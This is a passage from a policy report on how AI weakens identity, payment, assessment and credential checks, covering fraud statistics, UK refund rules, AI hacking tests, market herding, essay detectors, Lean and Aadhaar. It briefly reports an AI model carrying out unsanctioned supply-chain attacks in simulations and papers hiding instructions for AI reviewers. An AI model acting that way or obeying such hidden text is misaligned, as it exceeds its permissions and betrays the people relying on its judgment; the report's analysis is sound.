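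The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first counted complaints involving AI separately in its figures for 2025. Americans reported losses of $20.9 billion that year, up 26%, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or about 4%, according to PPC Land. Calls that used a cloned voice to impersonate a relative in trouble cost just over $5 million. AI-assisted messages to businesses, typically sent in an executive's name, cost $30 million, not much more than Arup lost in a single case.

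These figures are too low, since IC3 counts AI only when the victim mentions it, and someone fooled by a convincing clone may never know it was fake. Impersonation of all kinds costs far more. IC3 lists $3 billion in losses from compromised business email and $798 million from people posing as government officials, but nobody knows how much of this involved AI. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) predicts that AI-enabled fraud will cost trillions of dollars within a few years, which is far above the official counts.

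Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports separate figures for unauthorised and authorised fraud in the first half of 2026, from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, and firms stopped another £810.5 million, about 70% of the unauthorised fraud attempted. Authorised losses rose 22% to £316 million. Criminals may be shifting from trying to get past the banks' checks to deceiving customers. But about 69% of the authorised cases were purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, and these don't require cloning.

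### Device keys and delays

A voice-clone detector can help when a criminal calls the bank, but not when a criminal has deceived the customer, because the bank then hears the customer's own voice.

A *device-bound key* lets a bank verify a payment without relying on the customer's voice. The customer's phone holds a private key in a protected chip. When the customer wants to pay someone £500, the bank sends the phone the amount, the payee and a random number. The phone displays the payment, the customer approves it with a PIN or fingerprint, and the phone uses the key to sign all three items. The bank then checks the signature. A voice clone can't produce that signature, however good it is, and a criminal can't reuse an old one because the random number changes each time.

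The weak point is registering a new phone. People lose phones, and if a bank will register a replacement for anyone who sounds or looks like the customer, a criminal only has to clone the customer's voice or face once. Banks can require approval from the old phone, a visit to a branch or a waiting period before the new phone can make large payments. A national identity system could also confirm the customer's identity, but it would need its own reliable way to enrol people.

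Keys don't stop authorised fraud either, since a customer who believes the story will approve the payment. A delay gives the customer time to ring the relative or colleague who supposedly needs the money. Since October 2024, British law has let payment firms hold a suspicious payment for up to an extra 72 hours.

The difficulty is choosing which payments to hold. On Faster Payments, Britain's main instant payment system, scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent in the year from October 2024, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Suppose a bank's software picks out the riskiest 1% of payments by value, and these contain half of the money going to scams. For every £1 million sent, the bank holds £10,000, of which £58 is going to criminals. It delays about £170 of honest payments for each £1 of fraud it holds. That is tolerable if the delay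 means a few hours' wait and a phone call, but not if it causes customers to miss a house purchase.

### The UK reimbursement rule

On 7 October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring payment firms to refund most victims of authorised fraud. The customer's firm must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It then recovers half from the firm that received the money. It can refuse customers who took too little care, unless they were vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

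A refund does not itself change the payment procedure, but the rule gives firms a reason to change it, especially firms where criminals have accounts. Those firms previously paid generally nothing when stolen money arrived. One firm told Frontier that the rule had prompted a review led by its chief executive, after which it began to hold risky payments, monitor incoming money and warn customers more clearly. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

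Frontier, which the PSR commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023, the last full year before it:

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | about 40,000 | about 35,000 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |

After adjusting for the usual summer peak, Frontier estimates that scam losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose made the largest cuts. The five that had received the most scam money for their size cut the rate by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this could be firms returning to normal after an unusually bad 2023, but the size of the falls and the interviews make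 the rule a likely cause.

Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Frontier estimates that the benefit would be £18 million higher if scams that victims hadn't yet reported fell in line with the rest. But losses on international payments rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that whole rise, the net result, including the extra £18 million, is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true benefit is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

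UK Finance's rising figures seem to contradict this, partly because UK Finance counts a claim when the firm closes it, while Frontier counts a scam on the day it happened. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of UK Finance's 2025 claims concerned payments made before the rule. This explanation weakens as time passes. In the first half of 2026, UK Finance recorded 25% more cases of authorised fraud than a year earlier, and most were purchase scams, which victims usually notice quickly. However, UK Finance also counts payments the rule doesn't cover, and PSR (2026) data on payments it does cover show claims holding roughly steady. The fall in the first year looks real, but it may not have lasted.

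Refunds could also make customers careless. The PSR sees no sign of this. Firms have rejected only 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, and the share has been falling. But firms told Frontier that this ground for refusal is hard to use, and in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed. Few people will take more risks because of a protection they haven't heard of, so any effect may not show until more of them know about it.

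Online platforms, where 58% of authorised fraud cases begin, pay nothing under the rule. UK Finance wants platforms and phone companies to help pay for prevention. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) set December 2026 for a formal consultation on changes to the rule.

### AI that can break into networks

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. By December, two OpenAI models had gone further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model had never done so.

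For the test, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI has acknowledged that its simulated networks also lack the defensive tools and the penalties for triggering alarms that an intruder would face in a well-defended one. A bank with a good security team would be harder to break into, but the result should worry any company that relies on nobody having the patience or skill to attack it.

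Officials in several countries had already reacted to Mythos. In April, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a meeting about what such models could do to banks' cybersecurity, according to *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* (Judge, 2026). *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks especially feared an outage in the systems that carry payments between them. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England published reports on the danger, which PYMNTS describes in *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). In August, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 about it.

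Older rules are more specific. British banks must identify the services that customers can't do without, such as payments, and set the longest tolerable interruption to each. Since March 2025, they have had to show that they can stay within those limits during a severe disruption. The rules require banks to assume that some attacks or failures will get past their defences.

### Patching faster or limiting the damage

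When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw that it repairs. A bank is then in danger for roughly

*days exposed = days to install the fix − days for attackers to build a working attack*

If a bank takes 30 days to install a security fix and attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw, the bank is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the bank is exposed for 28 days. Installing fixes twice as fast would still leave it exposed for 13 days.

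Banks can't install every update at once, because a bad update can do as much harm as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted banks and airlines around the world.

The case for defence is that AI also helps banks and their suppliers find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. Anthropic used this advantage in Project Glasswing, which gave the organisations with access to Mythos time to secure their own software. Attackers have to find flaws from outside, while a software maker has the full code and can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. Governments are also trying out AI for defence. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes tests of frontier models by the centre that coordinates cyber defence across departments.

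It is hard to say how much Glasswing achieved. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them, which defenders need more, was unclear. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards, so the participants had exclusive access for about two months. The Decoder reports that open models, whose safeguards users can remove, match the hacking performance of the best closed models from four months earlier. A large software company can fix many flaws in four months, but a small bank that waits for its supplier may not have received the fixes by then.

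A bank that gives an AI model access to its systems to look for flaws also has to guard against the model itself. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The alternative to hardening a bank is to design it so that a break-in does less damage, for example by separating its payment system from its email and requiring two people to release a large transfer. In the United States, banks that belong to the non-profit Sheltered Harbor back up customers' account data every night to a vault disconnected from their networks. If an attack destroys a bank's records, customers can still access their money.

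The AI models got through AISI's network even though it was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. Internal barriers made of ordinary software therefore deserve less trust than a physically disconnected copy of the accounts. But a disconnected copy doesn't stop criminals from stealing customers' data, and restoring a bank from one may take days. Banks also need to patch their software, because even a well-designed bank can't rebuild its systems every month.

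Smaller banks are likely to struggle with both, as Henry Paulson, US Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, argues in a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic (Paulson (2026), in *النظام المالي الأمريكي لا يواكب الذكاء الاصطناعي*). He wants smaller banks to have shared cyber defences and technical help, and wants AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure to report the first signs of a breach. He also proposes an approval process for new models, which would apply to AI itself rather than to the banks.

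### When many systems make the same decision

AI can cause trouble in finance even when no criminal is involved. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that wide use of the same models and data could make markets move together, and that banks might come to depend on a few AI suppliers. The economist Jon Danielsson (2026) expects most institutions to end up running the same few models. He argues that people are a steadying influence because they differ more from one another.

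Suppose 100 funds each have a 5% chance of deciding to sell on a given day. On average five sell, however they decide. But the chance of a mass sale depends heavily on how many separate models make the decisions:

| Models in use | Chance that at least 20 funds sell | Chance that at least 60 sell |
|---|---|---|
| 100, one per fund | about 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 5, each used by 20 funds | 23% | about 1 in 900 |
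| 1, used by all | 5% | 5% |

Moderate waves of selling are common with five models but a collapse is rare, whereas a market with only one model either stays calm or collapses. Real models would fall somewhere between fully independent and identical, because companies train them on much of the same text but users give them different instructions.

Something similar happened in August 2007, before modern AI. Several hedge funds that used similar computer strategies lost heavily within days, apparently because one fund's sales pushed down the prices of shares the others also held.

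Experiments with language models give some grounds for optimism. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve repeated classic herding studies with AI traders. The AI traders relied more on their own information than human traders did and were less inclined to copy the crowd, but they did herd when told to maximise profit. The experiments also tested only part of the danger, because traders who never copy anyone will still sell together if they run the same model on the same news.

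### Trading halts and central-bank loans

Stock exchanges already stop trading when prices fall too fast. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, and it stops for the day at 20%. A halt gives people time to check whether the news is as bad as it seems. It helps less if every model's recommendation is still to sell 15 minutes later. Traders who fear a halt may also sell sooner, while they still can.

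Banks also have to meet capital rules, which make shareholders' money absorb losses first. A separate rule requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. More capital makes a bank less likely to fail and gives depositors less reason to run. But the 30-day rule is designed for withdrawals spread over weeks. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which was exempt from the full rule, withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. AI that manages companies' cash could move it even faster, and at many banks at once.

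In theory, a sound bank can borrow from the central bank, which takes some of its assets as collateral, or security for the loan. Silicon Valley Bank had placed too little collateral with the Federal Reserve in advance and couldn't move the rest there in time. To prevent this, the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and academics, proposed in 2024 that banks be required to place enough collateral beforehand to borrow as much money as could leave quickly.

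Suppose a bank has £100 billion of such deposits. It keeps £20 billion at the central bank, which will also lend it 95% of the value of its £60 billion in government bonds. Together these provide £77 billion. If the bank also places £50 billion of mortgages with the central bank, which will lend 70% of their value, it can raise another £35 billion. It could then repay all £100 billion without selling anything.

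This is restructuring, because the bank's promise to repay depositors no longer depends on most of them being slow to withdraw, and they have much less reason to run. But collateral can't save a bank whose assets have lost too much value, as Silicon Valley Bank's bonds had. The central bank also takes on more risk if it lends too generously against mortgages, and banks can't use the assets they have placed with it to borrow elsewhere.

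The central bank must also be able to lend as fast as depositors can withdraw their money. Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have argued for lending that starts automatically under conditions agreed in advance, since officials may take too long to decide. This would work much like the triggers on the Thames, except that a false alarm could put public money at risk within minutes.

Lending to banks doesn't stop investment funds from selling. In 2022, British pension funds with similar strategies all had to sell government bonds at once, and the Bank of England bought £19 billion of bonds to calm the market. In 2025, it opened a facility that lends to pension funds and insurers in such a crisis. The facility covers only part of the market, and the American authorities appear less focused on the problem. Judge notes that when Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, announced a Federal Reserve task force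 on AI and similar technologies, his statement did not mention financial stability.

### Whether safer banks rely more on AI

If these measures work, banks may hand over more decisions to AI because mistakes seem less harmful. Danielsson describes how trust in AI could grow while it performs well in normal times, even though it has learned little about rare, extreme events. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) add that as AI replaces staff in critical infrastructure, fewer people are left who could step in, and reversing the change becomes more expensive. They compare this to the experience of utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks since.

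In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. The increase in use doesn't show that safety measures encouraged adoption, because firms have many other reasons to adopt AI, such as lower costs.

The closest evidence concerns deposit insurance, which protects customers when a bank fails. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared data from 61 countries for 1980–1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where regulation was weak. Protection can therefore lead banks to take more risk, but good supervision can limit that risk.

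Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI, though one could use the same kind of comparison as the research on flood insurance behind new levees. The opposite effect is also possible. The British reimbursement rule made payment firms bear more of the cost of fraud, and a bank that pays for its AI's mistakes has a reason to be careful about where it uses AI.

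## Exams, job applications and journals: when written work no longer shows effort or skill

Unlike banks, which mainly need to know who a customer is, universities, employers and journals need to know what a person can do, and they often judge this from written work. A good essay used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, because someone who didn't could hardly have written it, but now AI can write it for them.

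### How a costly signal works

A *costly signal* is an act that is evidence of a quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as his main example, but it applies equally well to cover letters.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 30 of them are strong candidates. A strong candidate needs one hour, worth £20 of their time, to write a letter tailored to the job. A weak candidate needs five hours, or £100, because they first have to work out what the job involves. Employers like tailored letters enough that sending one is worth £50 to any applicant.

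| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sending a letter | £50 | £50 |
| Cost without AI | £20, so they write | £100, so they don't |
| Cost with AI | £1, so they write | £1, so they write |

The letter separates the two groups only while

*cost to the strong < reward < cost to the weak*

Without AI, the employer receives 30 letters, all from strong candidates. With AI, the employer receives 100 letters, 30% of them from strong candidates, a share the employer could have guessed without reading any. Asking for longer letters doesn't help, because those also take almost no effort to write with AI.

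The example assumes that AI removes all difference between the groups. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' applications compared with other people's. If AI helps experts more, their applications may stand out more than before.

### How often AI work goes unnoticed

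In the best-known test, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues set up accounts for 33 invented students at the University of Reading in Britain and used them to submit 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to take-home psychology exams (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). Real students submitted 1,134 answers. The markers, who didn't know about the test, missed 94% of the AI submissions and gave them grades about half a classification boundary higher than the real students' average.

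GPT-4 is now far out of date, and a student who wanted to cheat would probably edit the answers. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a more recent study of graduate coursework, in which even experts in the subject were only marginally better than chance at spotting AI work.

Admissions staff do somewhat better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, but in 2025, 56% submitted at least one essay that the detector GPTZero classed, with high confidence, as mainly AI-written. GPTZero had flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so few of these are likely to be false alarms.

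Isley and colleagues also gave five admissions officers a mixture of AI and human essays. Shown one of each, an officer would find the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But about a third of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written were human work, according to GPTZero.

The programme didn't screen essays for AI, but readers still seem to have penalised applicants who used it. In 2023 and 2024, the typical AI user was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than a similar applicant who wrote unaided. After adjusting for the better quality of AI-written essays, the gap was about 6 points. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of this. If the penalty is real, it depended on whether a reader happened to suspect AI use, which is a poor way to enforce a rule. The programme overhauled its admissions process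 after seeing the results.

AI also improved the essays, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants gained most. Essays written before AI had therefore partly measured fluency in English, although admission to a public policy programme should mainly depend on other abilities.

### How often detectors accuse the innocent

Text detectors look for statistical patterns in the wording, much as image and video detectors look for traces of synthesis. The best ones have improved. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram could limit wrongly flagged human texts to 0.5% without missing much AI writing. Open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78%, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute (2025).

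If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest essays, a student who writes 40 honest essays during a degree would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because some people's style looks more like AI than others', so a few students would face repeated accusations.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of 642 published papers. Neither flagged any original abstract from 2013–15. Of those from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%, though some of these authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher.

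The researchers then asked an AI model to improve the prose of the human abstracts. GPTZero flagged 38–49% of the results and Pangram 64–80%. A detector can therefore correctly identify AI-edited wording without showing whose ideas the text contains, which is usually what a university wants to know. Tools designed to disguise AI text defeated both detectors almost completely. A university that relies on detectors may punish students who used AI to polish their own work and miss those who disguised AI text as their own.

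These were abstracts by professional researchers, not student essays, and results vary a lot between samples. *Designing AI-resilient assessment in higher education* cites an earlier test in which GPTZero flagged more than 20% of some sets of human writing as AI-generated. A detector's score may justify talking to a student, but it is weak evidence for punishing them.

### Changing the rules or changing the task

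Many universities tell students which uses of AI they allow, often with a "traffic light" for each assignment. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) call such measures *discursive* changes. According to Duke Kunshan University's guidance on the paper, these changes work only if students know, understand and choose to obey the rules. *Structural* changes alter the task so that the grade is valid even if students break the rules about AI.

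A lecturer might let students use AI to plan an essay but not to write it. Nobody can check whether they comply, so honest students lose marks to dishonest ones. If the lecturer instead questions each student about the essay for ten minutes, a student who had AI write it must still understand it to do well. However, this takes 50 hours for a class of 300.

The master's programme is good evidence for the first half of the argument, since most applicants broke a rule they had signed. The second half rests more on reasoning than on trials. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2026) is somewhat sympathetic but objects that redesign takes so long, and universities have so little money, that trust in degrees could collapse first. He wants universities to keep using rules in the meantime without letting them displace the redesign.

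The University of Sydney is going further than most by moving all its assessments into two "lanes". In Lane 1, the secure lane, students work in person under supervision and staff control any use of AI. In Lane 2, the open lane, students work unsupervised with whatever tools help them. Lecturers may no longer restrict AI at all in open assessments, according to slides from the university, which couldn't enforce such restrictions.

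This makes more sense when secure assessment also moves to the level of the whole degree. It operates mainly at that level at the University of Sydney, according to the university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, so not every essay has to prove what a student knows, as long as enough supervised tasks do so before graduation. The idea dates from 2023, and the university began assigning its courses' assessments to the new categories in 2025. Curtin University, also in Australia, has adopted a two-lane approach. Sydney doesn't seem to have published any measurements of whether its graduates know more or cheat less, so its plan shows one way to restructure but isn't yet evidence that restructuring works.

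*The off-ramp* argues that the approach will undo progress on inclusive education, because only supervised tasks will count as proof that a student deserves the degree. Students who struggle in exam halls would lose most. In Boston University's *AI Will Break Assessment Before It Fixes It* (2026), the information systems professor Chrysanthos Dellarocas says he would rather assess how students think, revise and respond to feedback, but warns that this could widen the gap between rich and poor institutions.

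### Supervised exams and unassisted writing

Supervised exams still work, because answering well in an exam hall remains much harder for a student who hasn't learned the material, whatever AI can do outside. Ordinary hardening can deal with the remaining threats, such as hidden earpieces.

But universities had reasons for moving away from in-person exams. Scarfe and colleagues note that take-home exams reward memory less, suit students with mental health conditions or other responsibilities, and save money. In-person exams also can't test whether someone can research a question for weeks and revise the answer. Replacing a take-home essay with an in-person exam is restructuring by this report's definition, even though the exam is the older form, and it has drawbacks like any other restructuring.

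Another argument for keeping unassisted writing has nothing to do with grades. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) distinguishes texts that are products from texts that are a means to something else. A student may need to write an essay on the causes of the First World War even though nobody needs another one. Fourie describes how critics of delegating prose to AI believe that writing is part of how people come to understand a subject, while advocates point to measured gains in output and quality. These arguments partly concern different things, since a better text doesn't show that its author learned more.

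This argument is strongest for children, who are still learning to write. In September 2026, the two largest American school districts imposed one-year moratoriums on student AI use. New York's ban applies up to eighth grade (usually age 13 or 14) and affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*). Some high schools will run supervised pilots, and teachers may still use AI for planning (ABC News, 2026, *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students*). Los Angeles blocks generative AI on the laptops and tablets it provides to its roughly 378,000 students.

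Both districts had banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their position within months. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, expects organised opposition if they soften it again. He also reports that New York's moratorium came after the city proposed a traffic-light policy in March 2026. The policy gave almost all student use a yellow light, which left teachers to decide, and parents objected so strongly that the city withdrew it.

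The bans can protect writing practice in the classroom but not homework, because students have AI on their own devices (Ross, 2026, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*). Schools that still grade essays written at home also need to change the task.

### Cover letters on a freelance platform

The most detailed study of what happens when writing stops being a reliable signal is *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which looks at hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024.

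The researchers had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one fitted the job. They also used click records to measure how long workers spent reading the job post and writing a proposal, which was usually less than two minutes. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals, even when comparing different applications by the same worker. Better-tailored proposals also predicted that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers apparently knew this, because a proposal that scored one standard deviation above average improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when the average bid was about $150.

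AI then weakened each of these links. By 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15, and the score no longer predicted a successful job. Proposals written by the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. The AI-written proposals that workers spent less time on scored higher. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

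These changes don't reveal who lost work as a result, because AI may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how productive workers were. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They inferred workers' abilities and costs from their bids and effort, then simulated the same market with no written signal at all:

| Outcome | Change without the signal |
|---|---|
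| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Total benefit to workers and employers | −1% |

The most able workers lose because they tend to have higher costs, so they can't win jobs by charging the least. Employers lose very little, since they get less able workers but pay them less. A hospital would probably lose more, because a bad hire there can do far more damage than a bad website.

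The losses come from a simulation of a more complete failure than had occurred by 2024, when employers in the real market still gave proposals some weight. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website and found that employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs there. It found no evidence of a change in wages or in how often workers and employers matched. This is some reassurance, but the study followed the AI tool for only six months, and average wages and match rates could stay the same while employers hired different people.

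Relying on work history is also hard on newcomers. In the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening that AI can't game, or short contracts that let employers learn about workers on the job. A paid trial is a better test than a letter, but an employer with 63 applicants can't give one to everybody.

### Journals and conferences

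Academic journals and conferences are also receiving many more submissions. Other researchers review each paper, normally without pay, and the time it took to write a paper used to limit how much reviewing they had to do. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 15,671 the year before. AAAI, another leading AI conference, had more than 23,000 papers to review for its 2026 meeting, up from about 13,000 a year earlier.

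Growth in AI research explains some of this. But Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that researchers who seemed to have started using language models then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review. Papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be.

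Preprint servers, conferences and funders have responded partly by limiting submissions. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them. CVPR, a computer vision conference, limited each author to 25 papers in 2025. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, now accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher. Caps reduce the workload, but they don't help reviewers tell good work from bad.

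A flat submission fee can do a little more, because it discourages weak papers more than strong ones. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference IJCAI charged $100 per paper, except when no author had another submission. If an author values acceptance at $1,000, submitting a paper with a 30% chance has an expected value of $300, well above the fee, but submitting one with a 5% chance has an expected value of only $50. The fee also discourages researchers in poor countries, for whom $100 is a lot of money.

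Other conferences have also tried to reduce the work of reviewing. At ICLR 2025, another AI conference, an AI model suggested improvements to more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews. For its 2026 conference, AAAI had AI write an extra review of each paper, without a score or recommendation. People still made the decisions in both experiments.

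Many reviewers already use AI without waiting for permission. Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable. If many reviewers use the same model, authors only have to learn what that model rates highly.

The political scientist Kevin Munger wants a deeper reform. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, he proposes that social scientists use AI for the routine parts of research and spend the time they save on reading, checking other people's analyses and talking to the public. He fears that they will instead make each other swear that they used no AI, and end up hunting for suspicious punctuation. Universities don't reward reading when they decide whom to promote, so his reform would require different criteria for academic careers as well as different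 journals.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics shows how far a field can go in replacing trust in an author with checks of the work itself. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, a team of referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014.

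Many mathematicians now use a program called Lean for this. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. To judge whether the proof is correct, a reader no longer needs to know who wrote it, how long it took or whether AI helped. Better AI makes it easier to fool a tired referee with fluent writing, but fluency doesn't affect the kernel's check.

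Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims in words, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement will pass. Most other fields have no equivalent. A computer can check the statistics in a medical paper, for example, but not whether the patients existed.

Journals also can't use Lean to decide which theorems are worth publishing, and AI can produce an endless supply of correct but pointless ones. A difficult proof used to be evidence both that a theorem was true and that its author was a capable mathematician. Lean can verify the theorem without the author's help, but a department that wants to hire a capable mathematician may have to question candidates about their work in person, as examiners do with doctoral students.

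## Identification: Aadhaar and proof of personhood

An examiner who questions a candidate in person still has to confirm the candidate's identity. People usually prove their identity with documents, but Noema warns that AI is bringing the cost of convincing fake documents and invented people close to zero. A government can harden its documents with better seals and scanners, or it can check each person against a central record. India chose the second option in 2009, long before generative AI, because of corruption and missing paperwork. Its system, Aadhaar, covers more than 1.3 billion people and is the largest test so far of restructuring identification.

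### How Aadhaar works

Indians used to identify themselves with ration cards, voter cards or letters from local officials. Many poor people had no such papers, while some people had several sets. Corrupt officials could also invent "ghost" beneficiaries and collect their benefits.

To enrol in Aadhaar, a person gives their name, address, date of birth and sex, and staff take their photograph and scan their ten fingerprints and both irises. Computers compare the fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled. If nobody matches, the person receives a random 12-digit number.

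One fingerprint would not be enough to tell whether a new Aadhaar applicant is already enrolled. If two strangers' prints wrongly matched once in 100,000 comparisons, each new applicant would match about 13,000 of the 1.3 billion people on file. With ten fingerprints and two iris scans, false matches are rare enough for staff to check by hand.

Authentication is a simpler task. A shop's device sends the customer's Aadhaar number and a fresh fingerprint to the central system, which compares the print with a single record and returns yes or no. The check can fail if manual work or age has worn down the customer's fingerprints, if the internet connection drops, or if nobody has linked the Aadhaar number to the customer's benefit record.

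A forged document is little use against a biometric system like Aadhaar, but a copied fingerprint can get past it, and people can't replace their fingerprints. Criminals in India have copied fingerprints from land records, moulded them in silicone and used them to empty people's bank accounts.

### Bank accounts and direct payments

Aadhaar is the base of India Stack, a set of public digital systems that any bank, agency or developer can use. A bank can open an account from a customer's Aadhaar record, without paper documents. Once the customer links the account to their Aadhaar number, the government can send benefits straight to it, so no local official handles the cash. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, lets the customer send money instantly to an account at any other bank. UPI payments rely on a phone and a PIN, so Aadhaar's main contribution to them was helping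 people get accounts.

World Bank surveys found that the share of Indian adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017. By August 2025, UPI was handling more than 20 billion payments a month. Aadhaar was not the only cause of the rise in accounts, because the government also ran a huge campaign from 2014 to open free accounts. Nearly half of account holders hadn't used theirs in the year before the 2017 survey.

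There is good evidence that direct transfers can reduce fraud. India used to subsidise cooking gas by selling cylinders to households cheaply, which tempted dealers to claim cylinders for invented households and resell them to businesses. The economist Prabhat Barnwal studied a reform that made households pay the market price and sent the subsidy to their bank accounts. Recorded household purchases fell by 11–14%, which suggests that much of this gas had never gone to households. The government claims far larger savings across all its programmes, but those figures can include savings from cancelling the ration cards of real families who needed the food.

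### Food rations in Jharkhand

India's largest welfare programme sells grain very cheaply through local ration shops. In 2016, the poor eastern state of Jharkhand began putting fingerprint readers in these shops. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) measured the effects using a randomised rollout across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. Shops in 87 subdistricts received the readers first, and the other 45 served as the comparison group.

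The readers did not reduce *leakage*, the grain that leaves government warehouses but never reaches the intended households. Collecting rations cost the average household about 17% more, counting fares and lost working time, partly because more trips ended without any grain. The average household still received about as much as before, but benefits fell by about 10% for the 23% of households in which nobody had an Aadhaar number linked to the ration card.

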